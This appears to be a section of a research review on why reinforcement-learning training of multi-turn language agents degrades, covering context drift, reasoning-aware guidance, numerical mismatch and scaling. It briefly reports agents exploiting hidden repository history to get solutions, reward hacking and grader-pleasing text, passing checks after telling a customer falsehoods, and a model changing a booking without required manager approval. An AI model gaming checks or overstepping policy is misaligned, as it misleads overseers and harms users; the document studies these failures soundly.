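In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep their conversation and files from one task to the next. They gave agents up to 20 tasks in a row on a simulated phone (the GAIA2 benchmark) or up to 40 software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro), and compared the results with the same tasks in fresh sessions. Of the three leading models they tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 points of their fresh-session averages, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points.

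All three models wrote 20% to 60% less text in continuous sessions, and they inspected 24% to 32% fewer files on software tasks. Exploring less is not always a fault, since Opus and GPT could reuse what they had learned about the code and lost little accuracy.

Some habits did carry errors forward. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs with scripts like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked. The scripts were not assigned at random, so harder tasks might explain some of the difference.

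In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a faulty setup let agents find the correct solutions in a project's hidden history. By the third task they were solving everything this way, which agents in fresh sessions never did. An agent can come to rely on a successful shortcut within one session, without any change to its weights.

When the team let the models keep up to a million tokens of history instead of 200,000, all three did worse on software tasks, and DeepSeek scored 15.1 points lower than in fresh sessions. So losing old information can't be the main problem on those tasks, and the long history itself seems to hurt performance.

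They then trained Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, on 9,600 phone tasks. Some versions began each training episode with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, most of it unsuccessful. The table gives success rates on software repair, which was not part of this training.

| Training | Fresh sessions | One continuous session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
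| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Training on long histories closed most of the gap. This is good evidence for distribution drift, since the model did badly in situations it had rarely encountered and improved once training included them. The last version also ran tests in 2.7 turns per software task, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained model, so training restored a useful habit that long sessions had suppressed. The result still provides little evidence about the Echo Trap, because Froger and colleagues didn't measure whether attempts at the same task became more varied. They also state that they didn't separate outdated beliefs from other causes, such as poor summaries of earlier work or reduced effort.

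### Which links have been tested

These studies test several effects of drift by changing something and observing the result. The step from drift to lost exploration remains an inference.

| Proposed link | What researchers changed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs lower scores | They supplied the correct state | Tested, and explains part of the loss |
| A model's own errors in the context cause more errors | They removed old turns | Tested on a simple task |
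| Context alone can make a model converge | They kept the weights fixed | Tested without a task or environment |
| Unfamiliar long histories lower scores | They added such histories to training | Tested with one model |
| A useless ending distorts credit for early turns | They ended episodes early | Tested on failed attempts only |
| Odd tool output makes training unstable | They removed episodes with void turns | The filter works, but the role of tool output is inferred |
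| Distorted credit reduces exploration | Nothing | Inferred |
| Drift leads to an Echo Trap | Nothing | Inferred |

A direct test could train the same model on two versions of a game, one that shows the full state every turn and one that shows only what has just changed. If drift contributes to the Echo Trap, the model trained on the second version should lose more variety in its actions during training, even in positions it can still solve. Running the untrained model on both versions would show how much of the repetition comes from the context alone.

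## Guidance that judges or corrects the reasoning

An agent that has lost track of the situation often writes its mistake in its reasoning before acting on it, so training could correct the mistake there. But when training rewards only results, the reasoning affects the reward only through the actions that follow. Several research teams argue that the reasoning can therefore deteriorate. To prevent this, they propose *reasoning-aware guidance*, a training signal that judges or corrects the reasoning text.

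Rewards for results alone can favor correct reasoning only weakly. Suppose a correct description of a Sokoban grid leads to success in 22% of attempts and a muddled one in 20%. If each update multiplies a description's share by exp(average reward), as in the earlier example of two strategies, the muddled description needs about 110 updates to fall from half of all attempts to a tenth. An extra reward of 0.5 for a correct description would reduce that to about 4 updates.

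The argument for guidance is weak when good reasoning clearly improves the moves, because the reward for results already reinforces it, or when reasoning makes no difference, because losing it does no harm. Guidance matters most between these extremes, for example when reasoning helps only on rare, hard puzzles or needs practice before it helps at all.

### Shrinking reasoning in RAGEN

In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues measured the length of the reasoning at different points in training and also trained versions that answered without reasoning. For this comparison, they named the two Bandit options after professions. The model trained on Teacher and Engineer, then had to choose between Librarian and Trader. In both pairs, the profession that sounds riskier has the higher average reward. A reversed version of the game goes against these associations.

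| Average length in tokens | Before training | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, with reasoning | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit, without reasoning | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Reversed Bandit, with reasoning | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Sokoban, with reasoning | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
| Sokoban, without reasoning | 68.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

The measured length of reasoning in Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to 90. The count is above zero even for the versions without reasoning, so it probably includes some other text. After subtracting the counts for those versions, reasoning fell from about 240 tokens to 30 in Sokoban and from 53 to 5 in Bandit, or roughly 90% in both. These figures show about the same decline in Bandit, a single-turn game, although the RAGEN paper presents fading reasoning as a problem of multi-turn tasks.

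| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | New names | 100% | 81.3% |
| Bandit | Reversed rewards | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban | New symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Sokoban | Larger puzzles | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Sokoban | FrozenLake | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Reasoning helped in Bandit but brought no clear benefit after training on Sokoban. With 256 test puzzles, the 7.4-point gap on new symbols is about twice its standard error, and it is the largest of four gaps, so it is safer to conclude that reasoning didn't help than that it did harm. The Bandit result is also limited, because all the test prompts use the same pair of new names. Still, reasoning shrank as much in Bandit, where it was useful, as in Sokoban, so shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse.

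Wang and colleagues suspect that sparse, delayed rewards can't distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error. In one of their examples, the Sokoban episode described at the start, an impossible plan still ended in a positive reward. They call for rewards that reflect the quality of the reasoning, such as credit for partly correct steps, but didn't test any. They used only a penalty of 0.1 for a response in the wrong format, which a model can avoid by writing nonsense between the correct tags.

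### Thought collapse

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a similar failure in *GTR*, a month before the RAGEN paper, and tested a remedy. They trained vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Their main task was Points24, a card game in which the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24. At each step, the model writes its reasoning, which the study calls a thought, and adds one number or symbol to the formula. The reward is 10 for a correct formula and −1 for an illegal move or for ending the game without a correct formula. A game lasts at most 20 steps.

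The baseline was RL4VLM, an earlier method that trains the model with PPO on the environment's rewards alone. The model's thoughts soon became similar and stopped matching the cards. In one game printed in the paper, the model lists different cards in most turns, although the cards in the picture never change. It repeatedly describes the same unfinished formula and proposes another number. From the fourth turn on, every move is illegal. In a household task from ALFWorld, an agent that has to put a keychain in a safe chooses to look around in eight of ten turns, often after writing that the image isn't useful.

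Wei and colleagues named this *thought collapse*. It occurred in models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and doubling the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps didn't stop it. It was not prominent in three simpler card games that take only a few steps to play. The team concluded that it happened because the thoughts earned no reward. The tests of size and training length make too little capacity or training a less likely cause, but the two models are close in size, and neither test changed the reward.

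Thought collapse only partly matches the definition of an Echo Trap. The repetition grew during reinforcement learning, and GTR's later results show that a better policy was achievable. But the repeated moves in the printed card-game example mostly earned penalties, so reward for that pattern can't easily explain why it persisted. Reasoning that stays the same when the input changes also resembles template collapse.

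### How GTR corrects a thought

GTR (guided thought reinforcement) adds a second model, the *corrector*, to the training loop. Wei and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each turn in training works as follows:

1. The agent looks at the image and writes a thought and an action.
2. The corrector compares the thought with the image. In Points24, it also checks whether the agent is aiming for a formula that works, using a program that finds every correct formula for the four cards.
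3. If the thought is wrong, the corrector writes a better one.
4. The environment carries out the agent's own action and returns a reward.

The update then combines two objectives. PPO trains the actions, and an imitation loss trains the model to write the corrected thoughts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat h_t \mid s, \hat h_{<t})\right]$$

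Here, s is the situation, a is the agent's action, and ĥ is the corrected thought, and the sum runs over the tokens of ĥ. B contains the latest rollouts, and D contains the corrected thoughts from all of training. Thoughts and actions aren't completely separated, because the thought also counts towards an action's probability in PPO, with a weight of 0.5 in Points24 and 0.2 in ALFWorld.

PPO discards old rollouts after each round. If the imitation loss used only corrections from the latest round, the model could forget earlier ones as its policy changed. GTR therefore keeps every correction and draws samples from the growing collection, a technique called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The collection contains situations that the agent itself reached, so the model also learns what to write after its own mistakes.

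Imitation can also teach the model something it has never tried. If none of its thoughts involve starting a formula with a bracket, the corrector can supply one that does.

### Results in the card game and the household tasks

| Model on Points24 | Success rate | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | −15.30 |
| The same model after RL4VLM | 2.5% | −12.95 |
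| The same model after imitating corrected thoughts, without PPO | 11.0% | −2.88 |
| The same model after GTR | 17.5% | −2.17 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | −6.35 |
| GPT-4o with the formula program | 13.5% | −3.59 |

GTR raised success from 3.0% to 17.5%, while training on results alone made no progress. However, besides correcting thoughts, GTR also differs from RL4VLM by rewarding correct formatting, discouraging repeated text and ending games that have become impossible to win. Zou and colleagues' experiments with T³ showed that ending episodes early can by itself improve training. The version of GTR without PPO also ended games early, so comparing it with the full method is more informative. Adding PPO to the imitation of thoughts increased success by 6.5 points.

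In ALFWorld, Wei and colleagues gave the agents only images and a list of past actions, without the usual text descriptions. The highest success rate during training was 17% for GTR and 4% for RL4VLM, compared with 6% for the starting model. MiniGPT-4, which the team had fine-tuned on expert solutions, reached 16%. There is no ALFWorld result for imitation without PPO, so it is unknown how much imitation and PPO each contributed there.

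Other versions of GTR did worse on Points24. Without dataset aggregation, performance improved early but then stalled. Imitating the corrector's actions as well as its thoughts also gave poor results. GPT-4o sometimes approved an action that didn't follow from the thought, and strict imitation made it harder for the agent to correct such errors from the game's rewards.

### A score compared with a corrected text

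Wei and colleagues also tried kinds of guidance that required fewer resources. In one version a judge model scored the agent's output, in another fixed rules did, and the score became part of the reward. Total reward rose somewhat with these methods, but the success rate didn't improve.

This can happen because much of the reward in Points24 comes from avoiding penalties. An agent that makes 12 illegal moves and then runs out of time gets −13, while one that ends the game immediately gets −1. The second agent scores 12 points higher without coming any closer to a formula. Wei and colleagues warn that a weak model with few successes can settle into such passive behaviour.

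A corrected thought also contains more information than a score. A right-or-wrong score gives at most 1 bit, while choosing one of the 17 numbers and symbols in Points24 can give about 4 bits. The corrected thought also includes the cards and a formula to aim for. A model that has never written a correct thought can learn from the correction, while a low score only makes its wrong thought less likely.

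The comparison still doesn't show that scores are useless. If the judge worked without the formula program, it may have given inaccurate scores because it couldn't solve the game either. The model also learned from the corrected text through imitation but from the scores through PPO, so the two versions differ in training method as well as in the amount of information.

### Is the gain distillation?

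The main objection to GTR is that it may work as *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger one by copying its output. In Points24, the corrected thought includes the next number or symbol to play, so copying the thought comes close to copying the solution.

Several results support the objection. Imitation without PPO produced 8 of the 14.5 points that GTR gained. When Wei and colleagues took the formula program away from GPT-4o, the agent no longer improved, so correction by a model that couldn't solve the game wasn't enough. On EZPoints, a two-card version of the game, GTR had a 94.5% success rate, compared with 48.0% for RL4VLM. Thought collapse was not evident in that game, so preventing it can't explain most of the difference.

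Wei and colleagues reply that their agent surpassed the corrector, with 17.5% success against 13.5%, but this difference may be due to chance. All the success rates in their Points24 table are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test games, and with that many games the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The evidence from EZPoints is stronger, because the agent's 94.5% is well above the 79.0% that GPT-4o achieved without the program.

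An agent that beats its teacher must have learned something beyond the teacher's own play, so GTR probably isn't pure distillation. But beating the teacher doesn't show that the corrections prevented decay, because they might only have given PPO a better policy to improve.

The most relevant ablation gradually reduced the weight of the imitation loss. The agent did not achieve the gains of the full method, and its outputs suggested a return to thought collapse. If the corrections only supplied knowledge, one might expect the agent to keep what it had learned and continue to improve through PPO. The result is the study's best evidence that training on results gradually degrades reasoning, but it isn't decisive, because weaker imitation also means less teaching, and the team identified the return of collapse by reading outputs.

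No ablation in the study settles the question. An experiment could keep the outside knowledge the same and change only how the agent receives it. For example, the RL4VLM agent could get a correct formula in its prompt, while the GTR agent got the same formula in a corrected thought. Another version could correct only mistakes in reading the cards, without suggesting a formula. If that also prevented collapse, distillation of solutions couldn't be the reason.

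### Rewards for describing the state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, tested a reward of the kind that the RAGEN paper had called for. The two teams share many members. In each turn, the agent describes the current image, reasons about its move and predicts what will be true after it. The environment provides the true positions of the objects, and a language model judges how well the agent's text matches them. The reward for the reasoning is

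$$r_{\text{reason}} = 0.5\,m(\hat s_t, s_t) + 0.5\,m(\hat s_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the true state, ŝ<sub>t</sub> the agent's description, ŝ<sub>t+1</sub> its prediction, and m a matching score between 0 and 1. An agent that correctly places the box to its right but wrongly predicts that a push will bring it onto the target earns 0.5 for that turn. Completing the whole task typically earns 10.

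Before adding this reward, the team compared reasoning formats. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, non-slippery FrozenLake, navigation through simulated rooms, and control of a robot arm. A fifth task, copying an image as vector graphics, had no changing state for the agent to predict. The table gives success rates.

| What the agent had to write | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Robot arm |
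|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action only | 57% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Free reasoning | 57% | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| A description of the current state | 56% | 68% | 74% | 0% |
| A prediction of the next state | 41% | 76% | 62% | 82% |
| Both | 61% | 71% | 79% | 91% |
| Both, with the new reward and turn-by-turn credit | 79% | 74% | 81% | 97% |

Free reasoning made no difference in Sokoban, as in RAGEN, but it was essential in the other three tasks. RAGEN's result therefore comes from Sokoban itself, or from how these models play it, and doesn't show that reasoning is generally useless to agents over many turns. A badly chosen reasoning format can also be worse than free reasoning. On the robot arm task, models scored 0% when required only to describe the current state and 66% when they reasoned freely.

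The last row combines the reward for reasoning with a finer division of credit between turns. Its largest gain is in Sokoban, from 61% to 79%, and the other gains are small. The robot arm's improvement from 91% to 97% may amount to two test episodes out of 32. The success rates on each of its four skills are all close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight episodes per skill. With other models on Sokoban, the combined method raised success from 63% to 92% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, but only from 36% to 39% for InternVL3 with 2 billion.

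In training runs that tested the two changes separately, rewarding reasoning alone consistently improved on the baseline. Finer credit assignment alone gave larger but less reliable gains and sometimes made training unstable. Training was most stable with both changes. These runs support the claim that judging the reasoning helps, but the test results in the table don't show how much.

The distillation objection applies less to VAGEN than to GTR. VAGEN's judge has access to the true state, which the agent can only see as an image, but the judge never proposes a move, so the agent still has to find the solution itself.

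VAGEN also used a numerical score successfully, although GTR's comparison might suggest that scores don't work. This is probably partly because VAGEN's judge could compare the model's descriptions with the true state. VAGEN's model may also have written more correct descriptions for the reward to reinforce, since it solved 14% of the Sokoban puzzles before training, while GTR's agent won only 3% of its card games. A score may be enough for a model that is sometimes right, but one that is almost always wrong needs an example to learn from.

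### Rewards for planning, prediction and stated beliefs

Fixed rules can replace a judge if they can check the relevant behaviour. In *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents tagged their reasoning steps as planning, exploration or reflection. Fixed rules rewarded actions that helped to solve the problem, and the agents also received the usual reward for the final result. The team tested the method on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Its model with 7 billion weights reached 83.6% on the hardest set of unfamiliar tasks.

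The RLVMR agents also took fewer redundant actions and recovered from errors more often. Redundant actions are more closely related to the Echo Trap than the success rate is, because an agent that repeats itself from turn to turn takes many of them. But having fewer of them doesn't show that the agents explored more, since a policy that always follows one efficient route would also take few redundant actions.

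A reflection step can earn such a reward without affecting the outcome. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* makes this objection to most process rewards, which are given for steps that look like searching, reflecting or checking. Its method, CVT-RL, changes the record of the episode, for example by deleting a step, to estimate what that step contributed. If an agent writes "let me check this" and would have succeeded equally often without it, the sentence should get little credit.

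The comparison in that study is also useful for the distillation question. CVT-RL reduced the measured rate of reward hacking from 7.2% to 3.9%, and human reviewers found a similar drop, from 8.1% to 4.6%. The baseline had access to matching information, so the gain is hard to explain by extra knowledge alone. However, these figures concern shortcuts and unsupported reasoning, and an agent could avoid both while following a single strategy.

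Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did without the stronger model. Their framework, EnvRL, adds two training objectives that use the agent's own experience. The agent learns to predict the next state and to work out which action led from one state to the next, a task called inverse dynamics. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the success rate rose by 4.6 points on ALFWorld, to 77.4%, and by 10.2 points on WebShop, to 67.0%.

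Distillation can't explain these gains, since the extra signal comes from what happened in the environment. But EnvRL teaches the model how the environment works and doesn't judge the reasoning before an action, so it supports only part of the case for guidance. EnvRL's baseline scores match those in Feng and colleagues' tests of GiGPO with a model of the same size. Learning to predict the environment helped slightly more than GiGPO's finer credit assignment on WebShop and much less on ALFWorld.

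An accurate description of the state is of little use if the agent ignores it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) addresses agents that stop too early and guess, or fall back on fixed patterns despite the evidence. Its method rewards the beliefs an agent states during the episode, to encourage the agent to act on them. In one task, the agent has to find a red cylinder in a scene with cups. If it considers two locations equally likely, it should look again, but a reward based only on the final answer would still reinforce a lucky guess.

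### Higher scores and falling variety

The scores in these studies don't directly measure diversity. Wei and colleagues developed GTR in response to a rapid loss of diversity, but they illustrate that loss with examples and don't measure it before and after their remedy. GTR also limits variety through its low sampling temperature of 0.2, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. If the model would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become about 88% and 12% at 0.2.

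VAGEN provides more direct evidence, which suggests that guidance does not keep reasoning varied. Entropy fell steadily during training both with and without the reward for reasoning. Early in training, the agents described Sokoban positions and plans in different ways. Later they mostly wrote a standard sentence about moving in some direction and pushing the box to the target, changing little except the direction.

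Such a sentence isn't necessarily a failure. If the direction is right, the text still depends on the input and contains what the agent needs for its move. *RAGEN-2* would class this as compressed reasoning, not template collapse. The VAGEN team didn't measure input dependence, so the printed examples are the only evidence for either reading. The gain from 61% to 79% in Sokoban does show that a reward for reasoning can improve results while the wording becomes more uniform.

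Rewarding reasoning text can also teach a model to write what pleases the grader, as happened in FrozenLake, where agents wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" in very different positions. The VAGEN team responded with a penalty aimed at this kind of repetition. The judge first turns the agent's text into a list of facts, and a program compares them with the true state using the F1 score, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the agent's statements that are true, and *recall* is the share of the true facts that the agent mentions:

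$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a position has four relevant facts, and the agent makes three statements, two of them true. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2, and the F1 score is 0.57. In Sokoban, the agent lost 0.1 if its F1 score was below 0.7 and its sentence was also among those it had written most often. This penalty therefore doesn't apply to a new mistake or to a familiar sentence that fits the position.

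Unlike the entropy bonus, this rule doesn't reward varied text that is wrong. But because it checks only the text, it can't detect an agent that describes every position correctly and then makes the same poor move each time. The VAGEN team expected the penalty to make agents explore more varied reasoning, but reports no figures for its effect on entropy, the variety of moves or success.

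## Rival explanations, and whether the collapse persists at scale

The remedies described so far assume that training fails because of what a model learns from its rewards, but it can also fail because of how engineers run it. Falling reward and spiking gradients look much the same whether a model has stopped exploring or the software has computed its updates from slightly wrong probabilities. Numerical errors, out-of-date rollouts and badly aimed penalties can all produce these symptoms, and the RAGEN experiments didn't include enough measurements to rule them out.

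### Numerical mismatch

Most training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights and should compute the same probability for any given token, but they do the arithmetic differently, so their rounding differs. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the usual number format, BF16, makes these differences large enough to make training fail. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, using 8 to cover a wide range and only 7 for precision, so the next number after 1 that it can represent is about 1.008. The older FP16 format covers a narrower range more finely, and its next number after 1 is about 1.001.

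Small errors matter because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the two programs differ by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction. Their probabilities for the whole response then differ by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 3,000 after 8,000 tokens. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but Qi and colleagues found that the gap still grew with the length of the response, and that it was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

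They then built a test that any sound algorithm should pass. They took a set of mathematics problems and kept the 1,460 that a model with 1.5 billion weights solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. Since the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, training should bring its accuracy close to 100%.

| Method | Number format | Highest accuracy in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
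| GRPO | BF16 | 73% in one training framework, 84% in another | Collapsed |
| GRPO, with a correction for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO, with a correction for whole responses | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

In the most convincing test, the team kept BF16 for training and switched only the sampling program to a more precise 32-bit format. Training became fully stable. The rewards, the problems and the way credit was divided hadn't changed, so the mismatch must have caused the collapse in this setting. Sampling was almost three times slower, so using FP16 in both programs is the more practical fix.

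These runs also show that uniform groups alone are not enough to cause a collapse. At 99% accuracy, all eight attempts at a problem succeed about 92% of the time, so most groups have no reward variance, but training with FP16 remained stable. This doesn't contradict the signal-to-noise account in *RAGEN-2*. That account attributes the damage to the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, and the objectives that Qi and colleagues print contain neither.

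It is unclear how much of RAGEN's collapse the mismatch could explain. Wang and colleagues used the same training framework and sampling program as some of these experiments, so their runs would have had a similar mismatch if they used BF16. But their agents wrote at most a few hundred tokens on average in Sokoban, while the mathematics model could write up to 8,000, so its errors could build up over far more tokens. In Bandit, the responses were already almost interchangeable at step 150, before the gradient spiked at about step 170, so a mismatch could have caused the spike without causing the repetition.

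The step at which a run fails is weak evidence of the cause. With BF16, a 3-billion-weight model became unstable after about 150 steps. Another run, which used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, collapsed after about 600 steps.

### Stale rollouts

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one set of rollouts. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts. The ratio of new to old probability corrects for some of this change, but clipping limits the correction. The old rollouts also can't contain mistakes that the policy has only just begun to make.

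In RAGEN's comparison, agents learned better from fresh rollouts than from sets reused for 5 or 10 updates. The data was on average 0, 2 and 4.5 updates old, respectively. But the comparison probably mixes the effect of older data with the effect of less data. If all the runs made the same number of updates, the run with tenfold reuse collected only a tenth as many rollouts as the run with fresh ones, which may also have slowed its learning.

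Staleness was mild in the RAGEN runs that collapsed. They made four updates per round, so the last update used data from a policy three updates old. Qi and colleagues also made four updates per set, and their FP16 runs were stable, which suggests that this much staleness doesn't cause a collapse by itself, at least in single-turn mathematics.

Staleness could also explain why filtering helped in the first RAGEN study. If discarding half of the rollouts left only two updates per round, the oldest data was one update old instead of three, so some of the added stability may have come from fresher data rather than the choice of prompts.

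### When correct answers become less likely

The study of entropy cycles by Li, Im and Li suggests a third rival explanation, because it found that penalties for failed attempts can also make similar successful attempts less likely. If the penalties outweigh the rewards, successful attempts become less likely even though their advantages are positive, an effect called *likelihood displacement*.

Take a group of four successes and four failures, with advantages of +1 and −1. Let a successful attempt's gradient have an overlap of 1 with itself, c<sub>s</sub> with each of the other successes and c<sub>f</sub> with each failure. After a small update, the log-probability of that attempt changes in proportion to

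$$1 + 3c_s - 4c_f$$

If both overlaps are 0.5, the result is +0.5 and the correct answer becomes more likely, as intended. If the failed attempts then contain more unlikely tokens, which produce larger gradients, c<sub>f</sub> could rise to 0.7 even if the texts are no more alike than before. The result would then be −0.3, and all four correct answers would become less likely.

This could become self-reinforcing. When correct and incorrect answers both become less likely, other text must become more likely, and much of that text is rare. If the model then samples more unlikely tokens and fails, the next penalties are even larger. Reward would fall and gradients would spike, even if the model had no initial tendency to repeat rewarded patterns.

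The evidence that this happens in agents comes from the small Llama model in the same study, which stopped collapsing on WebShop once it was trained to separate successes from failures. Some of the collapses in RAGEN fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the Echo Trap. In Bandit and Sokoban with GRPO, entropy rose quickly or changed erratically, whereas it should fall when a model is settling into a few fixed phrases.

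### How to tell the causes apart

Each explanation predicts that a different measurement will change first, and each suggests a different fix.

| Explanation | What should change first | What should restore training |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Trap | The model tries fewer different actions, and the rewarded pattern becomes more likely | More exploration, starting from an earlier checkpoint |
| Numerical mismatch | The two programs' probabilities for the same text move apart | FP16, or a more precise format for sampling |
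| Stale rollouts | More tokens reach the clipping limit with each further update on the same rollouts | One update per set of rollouts |
| Likelihood displacement | Successful attempts saved from earlier in training become less likely | Separating successes from similar failures, or weaker penalties for those failures |

The gap between the two programs is a useful early warning, because it grew before every collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Measuring displacement requires recomputing the probability of a fixed set of successful attempts at each checkpoint. A fall in reward variance is less specific. It fits an Echo Trap, but any fault that makes the model fail every time will also make its rewards equal.

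The order of events doesn't establish the cause, since one fault can trigger another. For example, a policy that has narrowed gives most alternatives a very low probability, and sampling one of them then produces a large gradient. A better test is to return to a checkpoint from before the decline and start several runs, each with one setting changed. If switching to FP16 removes the gradient spikes but the model still settles into fixed phrases, the run had two separate problems.

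A fix may prevent collapse without showing what caused it. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues tested several filters on Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model and counted a run as collapsed if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

| Prompts used for training | Best success rate | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | Yes |
| Highest reward variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | No |
| Half with the highest reward variance | 44% | No |
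| Half with the lowest reward variance | 29% | No |
| Chosen by total reward | 24% | Yes |
| Chosen by entropy | 20% | Yes |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | Yes |

The team presents these results as support for choosing prompts with high reward variance, which did give the best scores. But training on the half of the prompts with the lowest variance also prevented the collapse, and it beat training on all the prompts. Discarding half of the prompts may therefore itself stabilise training. The filters based on total reward, entropy and length probably discarded much less. They kept prompts until they reached 90% of the total score, which requires keeping nearly all the prompts if most have similar scores. The table appears to show one run per setting, so chance could also account for some of the differences.

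### Results by model size

Most of the evidence for the Echo Trap and template collapse comes from models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *RAGEN-2* compares four sizes of Qwen2.5 trained with PPO on Sokoban, FrozenLake, MetaMathQA and Countdown, and adds one Sokoban result for a model with 14 billion parameters.

| Weights | Average peak success without filtering | Average gain from filtering | Gain on Sokoban |
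|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.0% | 5.5 points | 22.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | 47.6% | 4.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 3 billion | 67.6% | 6.9 points | 16.0 points |
| 7 billion | 77.3% | 4.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | Not tested | Not tested | 4.6 points |

Success rises steeply with model size, but the average gain from filtering shows no clear trend. On Sokoban, the two largest models gained least. That might mean larger models need filtering less, but the gain also depends on how the batch is split between prompts and attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 3.2 points with 32 prompts and four attempts at each. Peak scores also can't show whether larger models collapse less often.

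The first RAGEN study suggests that familiarity with the task matters as well as model size. Larger models did much better on Bandit and WebShop, which use ordinary language, but only slightly better on the grid puzzles. Without training on the puzzles, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights solved 19.5% of Sokoban and 23.8% of FrozenLake. The trained model with 0.5 billion weights solved 20.7% and 21.5%. So even a very large model would begin training on these puzzles with few successes.

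Larger models can also become unstable. Thought collapse occurred in a model with 13 billion weights. Qi and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, which has 30 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token. It trained more stably and reached higher accuracy with FP16 than with BF16 under all three algorithms they tried. They note that such models tend to have a larger mismatch, since a small rounding difference can change which weights the model uses. Large models may be more at risk from this mismatch than small ones.

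### An agent trained only on the final state

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, trained a larger model on tasks that resemble office work. Their system, ThinkingBox, simulates businesses such as a hotel company and a car insurer. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up company policy and changes records in a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The agent gets a reward of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, so it earns nothing for good reasoning or individual steps.

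The team trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks and tested it on 507 others. Its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, according to *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a Microsoft post about the same experiment.

In one test task, a traveler asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20. The model's behavior had become more uniform, which is what the company would want in this case. The rise in average success makes it unlikely that the model had just become passive, which would also have led it to leave the booking alone.

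A reward for the final result was enough for a substantial improvement over many turns, without finer-grained credit or any guidance of the reasoning. A cruder reward for steps that look right could have done harm, because across 12 models, two thirds of failed attempts ended cleanly, included a change to the records and showed no error in the last tool response. The final-state reward can also miss failures. In 477 of the 507 test tasks, the program ignores the agent's last message, so an agent can pass after telling the customer something false.

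The training recipe included several modifications. Before training, the team estimated how often the model succeeded at each task and dropped tasks whose success rate was probably below 8% or above 90%. At a success rate of 8% or 90%, about half of all groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, and the share is higher at rates in between. During training, the team also replaced groups whose attempts all earned the same reward, generated new rollouts at each step and left out the KL penalty.

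The team trained two other models with LoRA and didn't replace uniform groups. These runs also generated rollouts and trained at the same time, which can make the data slightly stale. Average success still rose from 32.9% to 53.2% for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 5.7% to 13.3% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Improvement therefore didn't require replacing uniform groups, although the team had again chosen tasks of suitable difficulty.

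All of these runs were short. The main run reached its best checkpoint at step 50, after about 7,200 attempts, while reward in RAGEN's FrozenLake run didn't fall until about step 90, after roughly 11,500 attempts. The experiment shows that a model can improve a great deal before any collapse, but not that it could have kept improving indefinitely.

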